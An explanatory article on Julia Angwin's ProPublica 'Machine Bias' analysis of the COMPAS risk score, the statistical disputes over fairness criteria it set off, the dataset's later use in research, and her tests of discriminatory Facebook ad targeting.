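# Julia Angwin's influence on algorithmic accountability research, and the criticisms of her work

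## What did "Machine Bias" measure, and what did it conclude?

Julia Angwin is an American investigative journalist who tests computer systems and reports the results. She works in algorithmic accountability, the study of how automated systems treat the people they score or sort, and who is responsible for their errors. Her best-known contribution is "Machine Bias", an article the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published on 23 May 2016. Angwin and three colleagues tested COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants for the risk of reoffending, and concluded that it was biased against Black people.

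Julia Angwin came to the subject as a technology reporter with a degree in mathematics. According to her website, she worked at The Wall Street Journal from 2000 to 2013, where she led a team reporting on privacy, and at ProPublica from 2014 to 2018. She then founded two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup in 2018 and Proof News in 2024, and now also directs a project on independent media at Harvard's Shorenstein Center. She shares the credit for "Machine Bias" with ProPublica's data editor Jeff Larson, the reporting fellow Lauren Kirchner and the researcher Surya Mattu. Her name comes first on the article, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), and last on the statistical paper that accompanied it, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016).

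### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed it in 1998 to help criminal justice agencies place, supervise and treat offenders. The scores draw on 137 questions, some about criminal history and others about friends' drug use, a parent's imprisonment or fights at school, but none about race. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), a Florida State University study for the Broward Sheriff's Office, reports that about a third of the information comes from official records, a third from the defendant's answers to a questionnaire and a third from a scripted interview. Northpointe does not disclose how it turns the answers into a score.

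The score is a ranking from 1 to 10, not a probability. According to Northpointe's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), it compares a person with a "norm group" of other offenders. Someone who scores 4 looks riskier than 30 percent of that group and less risky than 60 percent. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

Broward County, Florida, which includes Fort Lauderdale, adopted the scores in 2008. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the county's jails were crowded and under a court-appointed monitor, and the sheriff's office decided to use the scores to identify defendants it could safely release instead of building another jail. Nearly everyone arrested in the county was scored soon after booking. Judges saw the scores when deciding who could go home before trial, but the county did not use them in sentencing. How much the scores affected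 release decisions is uncertain. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of the release hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS "in a couple years".

Angwin first read about such programs in 2014, in a short primer from the research institute Data & Society. In The Markup's newsletter *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), she recalled her shock that courts used software to predict crime. Her experience as a technology reporter made her doubt that it worked, since Google's advertising system, with all its data, had classified her as a man. So she decided to test one of the tools. Few independent studies existed. Blomberg and colleagues had found COMPAS about equally accurate for different races in Broward County but, as ProPublica pointed out, had not examined whether it sorted the races differently into low and high risk. The county also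 suited a test because it was large, it used the scores before trial, and Florida has strong open-records laws.

### From records request to dataset

Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the sheriff's office's scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, according to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The team discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial.

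To find out whether those people reoffended, the team downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, through 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Jail and prison records showed how long each person had been in custody, where they had little chance to reoffend. Some matches were wrong because clerks had mistyped a name or a birth date. In a random sample of 400 cases, the team found an error rate of 3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

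ProPublica based its definition of recidivism, or reoffending, on a guide from the vendor, Northpointe, which describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. The team therefore counted a new arrest within two years of the score. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes that came before the score. An arrest is only a stand-in for a crime, which limits any measure of reoffending drawn from this dataset. Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime*, a teaching case study built on the same data, notes that a person's chance of facing a charge depends on where police patrol and whom prosecutors pursue, and probably on race.

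Finally, the team reduced the ten-point scale to two labels. It treated every score of 5 or more as "higher risk", combining Northpointe's medium and high groups, because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies are more interested in people with medium and high scores than in those with low scores. Elements of Data Science describes the cut-off as arbitrary. The racial gap remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, with 16 percent of the Black defendants who had no new arrest falling in the high group, against 5 percent of the white ones. Larson and colleagues originally misstated Northpointe's low band as 1 to 3. ProPublica later corrected this to 1 to 4, and the counts did not change.

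### Four cells, several error rates

For its main comparison, the team included only people who were arrested again within two years or had spent at least two years out of custody. That left 7,214 defendants, most of them Black or white.

| Black defendants | Low risk (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

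| White defendants | Low risk (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| New arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| Total | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

The *base rate*, the share of a group with a new arrest, was 51 percent for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39 percent for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

The *false positive rate* is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk label. It was 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk label. It was 28 percent for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48 percent for white defendants (461 of 966). ProPublica opened its article with an example of each error. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8 and faced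 no new charges in the next two years. A 41-year-old white man with armed robbery convictions, arrested for shoplifting, scored 3 and later broke into a warehouse.

*Positive predictive value* is the share of higher-risk labels that were right. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk label, 1,369 (63 percent) had a new arrest, as did 505 of the 854 white defendants with that label (59 percent).

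Much of the later argument is about which denominator to use when calculating error rates. COMPAS wrongly marked 805 Black defendants as higher risk. They made up 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, nearly double the rate for white defendants. They also made up 37 percent of the Black defendants labeled higher risk, slightly below the corresponding figure of 41 percent for white defendants.

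Each way of counting has a matching test of fairness. *Predictive parity* requires the same positive predictive value in every group. *Calibration* requires each individual score to correspond to the same chance of rearrest in every group, so a Black defendant and a white defendant who both score 7 must be equally likely to be rearrested. *Error-rate balance*, one of the criteria Chouldechova (2017) examined in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. In Broward, COMPAS failed error-rate balance, with a gap between the groups of more than 20 percentage points in false positive rates and almost 20 in false negative rates. The gap in positive predictive value was four points. The two tables can't be used to test calibration because they combine the ten scores into two labels.

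ProPublica also reported that COMPAS was right 61 percent of the time, "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". That figure is the score's positive predictive value, meaning that 2,035 of the 3,317 defendants it marked as higher risk were arrested again. If correct low-risk labels also count, the score was right for 4,716 of 7,214 people, or 65 percent. COMPAS has a separate score for violent crime, and only 20 percent of the people it marked as higher risk were arrested for a new violent offence. Such arrests were uncommon, occurring among 11 percent of everyone in that sample and 8 percent of those with low scores. The false positive rate on this score was also about twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, at 38 percent and 18 percent.

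### The regressions

The tables don't adjust for age or criminal record, and either might explain why more Black defendants had high scores. To check, the team used logistic regression, which estimates how each trait changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. The outcome was a score of 5 or more, and the traits were race, age group, sex, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanor, and whether the person was arrested again within two years. This sample was smaller, at 6,172 people, mainly because the team dropped cases in which it could not find a charge within 30 days of the score.

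The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, about seven times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it. A logistic coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, and e raised to the power 0.477 is 1.61. In other words, a Black defendant had 61 percent higher odds of a higher-risk label than a white defendant with the same other traits. The figure in the article, though, was "45 percent more likely", which is a ratio of probabilities. D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a rerun of ProPublica's model, shows the conversion:

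risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

Here p₀ is the chance that the model's reference defendant gets a higher-risk label. He is a white man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge, and has no new arrest in the next two years. The model estimates this chance at 17.9 percent. For an otherwise identical Black man it is 25.9 percent, which is 1.45 times as high.

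The ratio is different for other defendants. For a man under 25 with three prior offences who is arrested again, the same coefficients give a 78 percent chance of a higher-risk label if he is white and 85 percent if he is Black. The Black defendant is therefore 9 percent more likely to receive the label, not 45 percent. ProPublica stated the 45 percent figure as if it held for Black defendants in general. Its 77 percent figure for the violent-crime score comes from the same conversion and has the same limitation.

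The regression could not show what caused the gap. COMPAS has no question about race, but some of its questions cover circumstances that differ by race. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, told ProPublica that it was hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that "accuracy goes down" if the designer omits them.

ProPublica's Cox model gave weaker evidence. A Cox model compares how quickly people in different groups reoffend, so it can include people followed for different lengths of time, in this case 10,314 defendants. ProPublica used it to test whether a high score separated riskier people from safer ones equally well in both races. White defendants with high scores were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants with low scores, and the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. The race-by-score term, which tests the difference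 between those ratios, had a p-value of 0.057, which means that if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 times in 100. The usual threshold is 5 in 100. ProPublica called the result "almost statistically significant" and still concluded that the score was "performing differently among racial subgroups".

According to the model's coefficients, low-scoring Black defendants reoffended at about 1.3 times the rate of low-scoring white defendants, while at high scores the two rates were within a tenth of each other. So the smaller ratio among Black defendants comes mainly from low scores that understated their risk. On the violent-crime score, ProPublica found no significant difference between the races.

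### The published conclusion

ProPublica stated its conclusion without qualification. Below the headline, it described software "used across the country to predict future criminals" and added, "And it's biased against blacks." In the body of the article, it wrote that the formula was "particularly likely to falsely flag black defendants as future criminals" and that neither prior crimes nor the type of charge explained the disparity. It was more careful about the scores' consequences, noting that people with higher scores stayed slightly longer in jail before trial but may also be poorer and less able to pay bond. Northpointe disputed the analysis before publication and later rejected the finding of racial bias outright in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*.

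ProPublica put its code and data online with the article, as *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. The database includes the defendants' scores, demographics, criminal histories, and time in jail and prison. *Elements of Data Science* later reran the main comparison from these files and got the same count in every cell of both tables.

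## Did the statistics justify the word "biased"?

In July 2016 Northpointe answered ProPublica with a 37-page critique by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, who had reanalyzed the same data. Their main objection, as equivant summarizes it, was that ProPublica chose statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates. If a larger share of Black defendants are arrested again, a sound score will place a larger share of them in the higher-risk groups, including more of those who are not rearrested. The critique called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules". Northpointe judged the score by whether a higher-risk label was right equally often for both races. By ProPublica's own counts, the rates were nearly equal, at 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

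### Tests of equal prediction

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016) also found no racial bias in COMPAS, though they said they were not advocating for it. They objected that ProPublica had ignored the established standards for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests, and applied those standards to ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants.

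One of their measures was the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. The similarity is weak evidence of fairness, because each figure compares defendants only with others of their own race. Adding a point to every Black defendant's score, if the scale had room, would leave both figures unchanged.

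Their regressions are more informative because they test calibration. With only age and sex in the model, Black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of a new arrest that white defendants had. Adding the COMPAS score cut that ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. The rearrest rates for Black and white defendants were 35 and 29 percent in the low group, 56 and 53 percent in the medium group, and 75 and 73 percent in the high group. These rates count against ProPublica's thesis, because if the score exaggerated Black defendants' risk, they would have lower rearrest rates than white defendants at each level.

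Flores and colleagues also reported no race effect for the violent-crime score, but their own table is less clear. At the same score, age and sex, Black defendants had 1.24 times the odds of a violent arrest. The improvement in fit from adding race implies a p-value of about 0.02, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.001 they recommended for a sample of over 10,000. This sample had only 3,967 people. If the difference is real, the violent-crime score understated Black defendants' risk.

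### ProPublica's reply

Angwin and Larson accepted part of the base-rate argument, calling it "true, but not the whole story" in ProPublica's general response. They argued that the score looked different to the people it misclassified. A judge wants to know how often such scores are right, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to be marked as dangerous anyway. That error was nearly twice as likely if the defendant was Black. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

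Northpointe had dismissed such error rates as having "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice. A judge can't know whether a particular defendant has been wrongly labeled high risk, because nobody yet knows who will reoffend. But a county deciding whether to keep the tool can look back at which defendants it misclassified, so the error rates are relevant to that decision.

Northpointe and ProPublica both counted the defendants who were labeled higher risk but had no new arrest. Northpointe divided that number by everyone labeled higher risk, while ProPublica divided it by everyone with no new arrest. The choice of total determines which race has the higher error rate. ProPublica's response confused the two totals, stating that 45 percent of "black, higher risk defendants were misclassified". The correct figure for that group is 37 percent, below the 41 percent for white defendants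 labeled higher risk.

ProPublica made a similar mistake in its point-by-point reply to Northpointe. It cited likelihood ratios, which compare how often reoffenders and non-reoffenders get a higher-risk label. Because the ratio was lower for Black defendants (1.6 against 2.2), ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. That conclusion ignores the groups' different base rates. The odds of a new arrest after a higher-risk label equal the ratio times the odds before it, which were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. The resulting odds are 1.70 and 1.45, or a 63 percent chance for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. Northpointe had already accused ProPublica of this base-rate error.

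ProPublica's other answer to the base-rate objection was its logistic regression, which still showed a race gap after adjusting for new arrests, prior offences, age and sex. Flores and colleagues thought the model was backwards because it used a later arrest to explain an earlier score. ProPublica replied that it was not trying to predict reoffending, only to test whether race was associated with higher scores among otherwise similar people. The regression is reasonable as a description, but it doesn't refute the base-rate argument, because a new arrest is only a rough sign of how risky someone was. COMPAS also uses information on work, schooling and drug use, which ProPublica's model lacked. If those risk factors are more common in one group, its members will tend to score higher than other people with the same outcome, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

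ProPublica had the stronger argument about the cut-off. Northpointe said that combining the medium and high groups inflated the false positive rate, and Flores and colleagues said the usual practice was to try both ways of combining the three groups. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell but the disparity grew to three to one. Northpointe's argument also holds with this cut-off, since rearrest rates in the high group were almost equal.

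Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism score for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica replied that it had tested the score on defendants awaiting trial because Broward County mainly used it for them. If the score was unsuitable for those defendants, the county deserves at least as much criticism for using it as the test itself does. Flores and colleagues' objection to ProPublica's Cox model is harder to answer. ProPublica had treated a p-value just above 0.05, in a sample of over 10,000 people, as evidence that the score worked differently by race, but the result was too weak to support that conclusion.

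### Why both kinds of fairness cannot hold

The conflict between equal predictive value and equal error rates follows from the definitions. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p. Then Np people have a new arrest, and a share 1 − FNR of them have a higher-risk label, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes Np(1 − FNR) correct labels. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong higher-risk labels for each correct one. Dividing the wrong labels by the N(1 − p) people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate, FPR:

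FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

A group's false positive rate is the product of three terms: the odds of reoffending, the ratio of wrong to right higher-risk labels, and the share of reoffenders labeled higher-risk. For Black defendants in Broward County, this is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 45 percent. For white defendants, it is 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523, or 23 percent. Both match ProPublica's original tables. The first term depends only on the base rate, which is the share of defendants who reoffend. So if two groups have different base rates and the same positive predictive value (the share of higher-risk labels that are right), they can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates, unless every higher-risk label is right.

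The formula also shows how much of the gap the base rates alone can produce. If COMPAS had had a PPV of 61 percent and missed 37 percent of reoffenders in both groups, the figures for ProPublica's whole sample, its false positive rates would have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. That is a gap of 16 points, compared with 21 in the real data, so by this calculation about three-quarters of the disparity would remain. The rest arises because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of Black reoffenders but only 52 percent of white ones. Its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants partly offset this effect.

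Several groups of researchers worked on this conflict in 2016. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that it arises for scores that express probabilities. If such scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of its members who reoffend. Let p be the share of the group who reoffend, x the average score of those who do, and y the average score of those who don't. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = [p/(1 − p)](1 − x). Two groups with different values of p can share both x and y only if prediction is perfect, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0.

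Chouldechova studied the version with high-risk and low-risk labels and focused on its consequences. A tool can meet the psychometric standard for predictive bias while one group receives more of the mistaken high-risk labels, and such a label can directly harm a defendant's case. On a Washington Post blog, Corbett-Davies and colleagues at Stanford likewise said that no risk score could satisfy both criteria, but their headline called the charge of bias "actually not that clear". Hardt, Price and Srebro preferred ProPublica's kind of criterion and proposed a definition of nondiscrimination that requires equal error rates. Srebro said that without equal error rates, one group is "paying the price for the uncertainty".

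### "Mathematically inevitable"

In December 2016, Angwin and Larson reported that this research showed the bias they had found was "mathematically inevitable". According to ProPublica, the researchers had found that the design of COMPAS and similar formulas "guarantees" that Black defendants will be wrongly identified as future criminals more often.

A critic can read the same theorem as support for Northpointe. If any score with equal predictive value must produce unequal error rates when base rates differ, then unequal error rates don't show a defect particular to this score. Northpointe had made a similar argument in July, when it called the difference a natural consequence. The theorem also applies to human judges, whose error rates ProPublica did not measure. equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* later made the comparison with human judgment, arguing that a person who gathers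 the information, analyzes it and decides alone brings an inherent risk of bias. The Broward data can't show whether COMPAS made racial disparities in release decisions better or worse.

But calling the unequal error rates "inevitable" also concedes too much to Northpointe, because they follow only if the designer insists on equal predictive value. Chouldechova showed ProPublica another way to interpret the Broward scores, which made them wrong equally often for both races. The share of higher-risk predictions that were correct stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants.

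ProPublica presented this as a possible way to reduce unfair labels without losing the ability to predict crime. But if the false positive rate for Black defendants falls to the white rate of 23 percent and the PPV rises to 69 percent, the formula gives a false negative rate of about 51 percent, up from 28 percent. High-risk labels are right more often because fewer people get them, but many more Black defendants who go on to reoffend are labeled low risk. The change also requires a different standard for each race: "You would have to treat people differently," Chouldechova said.

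The mathematics supports a narrower claim than either side made. A score can have equal predictive value for both races and still be unfair in another sense, and unequal error rates don't show that it exaggerates the risk of one race. The word "biased" in ProPublica's headline is accurate if it refers to the unequal burden of mistakes, but not if readers take it to mean that a Black defendant was less dangerous than a white defendant with the same score.

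### An error in the dataset

Both sides also used flawed data. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had removed people scored after that date who had no new arrest but kept those who had one. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the file of 7,214. Without them, the overall base rate of reoffending falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

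| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The correction barely affects ProPublica's central comparison. The false positive rate can't change, because it is calculated only from people with no new arrest. The false negative rate hardly changes, because the 998 reoffenders had much the same mix of scores as the others. The figures Northpointe preferred change most. Across all races, the share of higher-risk labels that were right falls from 61 to 52 percent, and for white defendants more than half of those labels were wrong. Northpointe, like Flores and colleagues, had used ProPublica's files without noticing the error.

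One of ProPublica's supporting arguments fails, however. In its July response, ProPublica pointed out that COMPAS rated 59 percent of Black defendants as higher-risk when 51 percent reoffended, but only 35 percent of white defendants when 39 percent did. The program seemed to overestimate risk for Black defendants and underestimate it for white defendants. Barenstein's corrected figures imply that about 57 percent of Black defendants were rated higher-risk and 43 percent reoffended, compared with about 32 and 30 percent of white defendants. At this cut-off, the program flagged too many people in both groups, though the excess was much larger for Black defendants.

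The corrected data slightly strengthen the base-rate explanation. Repeating the earlier calculation with them gives false positive rates of 43 and 25 percent, so base rates alone would produce about 18 points of the 21-point gap.

### Age and the race coefficient

Another criticism, made by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, was that ProPublica's regression assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score. In the data, the lowest score at each age falls steeply among the young and more gently later. Younger people reoffend more, and Black defendants in Broward were younger when scored, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants, so a model with the wrong curve might attribute to race an effect that comes from age.

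The preprint's charge that ProPublica assumed a linear relationship with age is inaccurate as stated. Its appendix reprints ProPublica's model, which sorts people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. When Rudin and colleagues ran a similar model with the same bands on their own version of the data, the race coefficient was 0.521, slightly larger than ProPublica's 0.477. The published version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), dropped the claim about linearity from its abstract and criticized ProPublica for assuming "a specific form for age".

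That weaker criticism has some merit. A single age band from 25 to 45 treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If the Black defendants in the band are younger on average, the race coefficient will include part of the effect of age. But that possibility doesn't show that age accounts for the whole coefficient.

Rudin and colleagues estimated the contribution of age, subtracted it from the raw score, and tested whether a person's race helped predict the remainder. Adding race to their linear model reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562, and they concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race once age and criminal history were known. However, a small fall in error is compatible with a real average difference between groups. For two groups of equal size, this fall corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.2 points on the raw scale, about the same as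 being four years younger on their age curve. They also lacked the answers about work, education and drug use, which they thought were highly correlated with race.

Jackson and Mendoza, replying for the company, said the researchers had mistaken an informal description in the practitioners' guide for the full model. Rudin and colleagues answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the description was an equation, and that the company now seemed to accept that age might enter the model nonlinearly. Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reconstruction had used charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they saw a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the score, which weakens their earlier suggestion that COMPAS hardly used criminal history.

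Their most useful evidence on the meaning of "biased" comes from testing a simple rule that predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and no arrest for anyone older. The rule's false positive rate was about 10 points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. By ProPublica's standard, age alone is a biased predictor. COMPAS had larger gaps than this rule, but anyone who accepts the use of age has to accept some of the same disparity.

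### What a new arrest measures

All of these tests use new arrests as the measure of reoffending. Flores and colleagues listed this among the limits of their study. They also wrote that racial differences in rearrest reflect "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", but treated higher rearrest rates as a sufficient reason for higher scores. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants offend.

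In Barenstein's corrected data, the base rate for Black defendants is about 1.4 times the rate for white defendants. Even without an extreme difference in policing, enforcement could account for that whole gap. This would happen if the two groups reoffended equally often and each Black reoffender was 1.4 times as likely to have a new arrest. The Broward records can't show whether this happened, because they contain no independent measure of offending. Convictions would not settle the question either, because a conviction still depends on an arrest. Rudin and colleagues agreed that convictions were a better measure for risk scores, but their conviction data were incomplete.

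This uncertainty also affects ProPublica's figures, since some of the people it counted as wrongly labeled may have committed crimes without being caught. But it is a more serious problem for Northpointe's defence, which treats unequal error rates as a natural consequence of unequal risk and so depends on the recorded difference in risk being real. If the true rates of offending were the same, the theorem would no longer rule out having both equal predictive value and equal error rates, and a score that rated Black defendants as riskier on average would be wrong about them as a group.

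## How did her investigations change research on algorithms?

Research on biased software was already twenty years old when "Machine Bias" appeared. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified such bias by whether it came from an existing prejudice, a technical limitation, or a mismatch between a system and the people who came to use it. By the late 2000s computer scientists were trying to prevent discrimination in automated classification, and in 2014 they held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which circulated in draft from 2014, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained how an employer's software could learn discrimination from past decisions, and why US employment law might not prohibit the result.

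Psychologists and criminologists had studied risk scores for decades, as Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021). Psychologists usually checked the scores for bias with the standards for educational and psychological tests, which Flores and colleagues later applied to COMPAS. But criminal justice records were hard to get. A researcher might spend years building the relationships that give access to them, often under an agreement that restricts sharing, whereas anyone could download ProPublica's files.

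### The question

Jon Kleinberg's account is the clearest evidence that Angwin's team set researchers a new problem. When Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, heard about the COMPAS dispute, he hoped to reduce the false positives without lowering the score's predictive value. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told ProPublica. He, Manish Raghavan and Sendhil Mullainathan downloaded the Broward data, found that they could not, and then proved why. They posted the proof in September 2016, four months after the article. Chouldechova posted her paper, which used the same data, in October.

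Angwin and Larson reported Kleinberg's account themselves, and they had an interest in showing that their work mattered. They also listed Hardt, Price and Srebro among the groups that had taken up the question, although the three researchers' paper used credit scores as its main example. But Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of the field, gives much the same account. He wrote in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that the investigation "generated copious academic debate" about whether unequal error rates matter, and he cites a dozen works from it, by philosophers and a law professor as well as statisticians and computer scientists.

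### The dataset

Researchers soon used the Broward files for work that had little to do with Broward County. New methods for making predictions fairer need to be tested on data, and reviewers expect a comparison with earlier methods on the same dataset, which is called a benchmark. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 fairness articles from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 software engineering studies, with searches updated to September 2025. The same three datasets were the most used in both reviews.

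| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues (558 articles) | Nepomuceno and Petrillo (95 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census incomes, 1994) | 118 (21%) | 48 (51%) |
| COMPAS | 81 (15%) | 30 (32%) |
| German Credit (bank loans, 1973–75) | 35 (6%) | 37 (39%) |

The surveys cover different kinds of research, so the higher percentages in the second column don't show that use has grown. They do show that researchers kept using the dataset after the original controversy. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) both still use it in their experiments. It also appears in teaching material, such as the *Elements of Data Science* case study and the exercise from D-Lab, a training centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

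The COMPAS dataset appeals to researchers partly for technical reasons. Its records come from a real institution and include race, and base rates differ between groups, so fairness criteria conflict. Bao and colleagues put more weight on how computer science conferences work. Researchers sometimes have less than a week to answer reviewers with a new experiment, which favours free datasets about people. Once an important paper has used a dataset, later papers that leave it out risk rejection. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), for example, accepted the objections to COMPAS but used it anyway, because the method it was improving on had been presented with that dataset.

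Those objections go well beyond the extra reoffenders that Barenstein found. Fabris and colleagues note that the files don't clearly show whether a defendant was released or detained before trial, which anyone comparing release policies would need to know. The files also link names to race and criminal history, so identifying the defendants is trivial. Publishing the data let critics check ProPublica's work, but it also spread thousands of people's arrest records through computer science departments.

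Some problems lie in what the records mean. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things". She took three past arrests as a sign only that a Black man had been living in the city, while the same record for a white man suggested real trouble. An algorithm that treats both records as three prior arrests misses that difference, and adjusting its error rates will not restore it. Some researchers had also lost sight of the subject. One member of Bao's team had several times reviewed manuscripts that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable outcome for a defendant, because programmers call that label "positive".

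They advised researchers to stop using COMPAS as a generic example and to use a well-designed simulation where a method needs only a demonstration. They did not object to research on criminal justice that takes the context seriously. Later experiments give a further reason not to rely on one benchmark. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods for reducing unfairness on 44 datasets, with 136 combinations of dataset and protected traits. The ranking of the methods changed from one combination to the next and none was consistently best, so a method that does best on COMPAS may do badly on other data.

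Researchers can still use the data to study Broward County. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) asked whether Black and white defendants in the same COMPAS risk group were rearrested at the same pace after release. They compared the two groups' rearrest curves, then shuffled the race labels many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. They found no significant difference in the first months, but after about nine months a gap became detectable among low-risk defendants, and it remained when they compared people with identical scores. ProPublica's Cox model had pointed to the same group. Han and colleagues suggest that housing, employment and social support may explain the gap. Policing could also contribute, since the study measures rearrests.

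### Advertising

Angwin's second line of influence began with a much simpler test. In October 2016 she and Terry Parris Jr. reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", a category the company inferred from users' activity. They had bought an ad aimed at house hunters that excluded people with African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinities, and Facebook approved it. US law prohibits racial discrimination in housing ads. The test needed no statistics, because one approved ad proved that the system allowed the exclusion. Facebook promised changes, but in 2017 it approved dozens of rental ads that Angwin and two colleagues bought to repeat the test.

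*Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (Speicher et al., 2018) then showed that banning sensitive categories would not be enough to prevent discrimination, because advertisers could exclude the same people through other traits or by uploading a list of names. In 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups, agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender and some kinds of location.

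All of this concerned the advertiser's choices. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) examined how Facebook's own system delivered ads when the advertiser excluded nobody. After an advertiser picks an audience, the platform still decides which members see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. The researchers spent over $8,500 on ads with identical targeting and varied the content or the budget. The audience reached was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber job ads, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75 percent Black for taxi job ads.

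They tested whether users' clicks caused the skew by making stereotypically male and female images almost fully transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads to different audiences, evidence that software had classified the images before anyone could react to them. ProPublica's tests could not have found this because they checked which ads Facebook accepted, not who saw them.

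In 2022 Meta, as Facebook's parent company was by then called, settled a case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivered housing ads. Its Variance Reduction System compares the racial and gender make-up of the people who see an ad with that of the people who could have seen it:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

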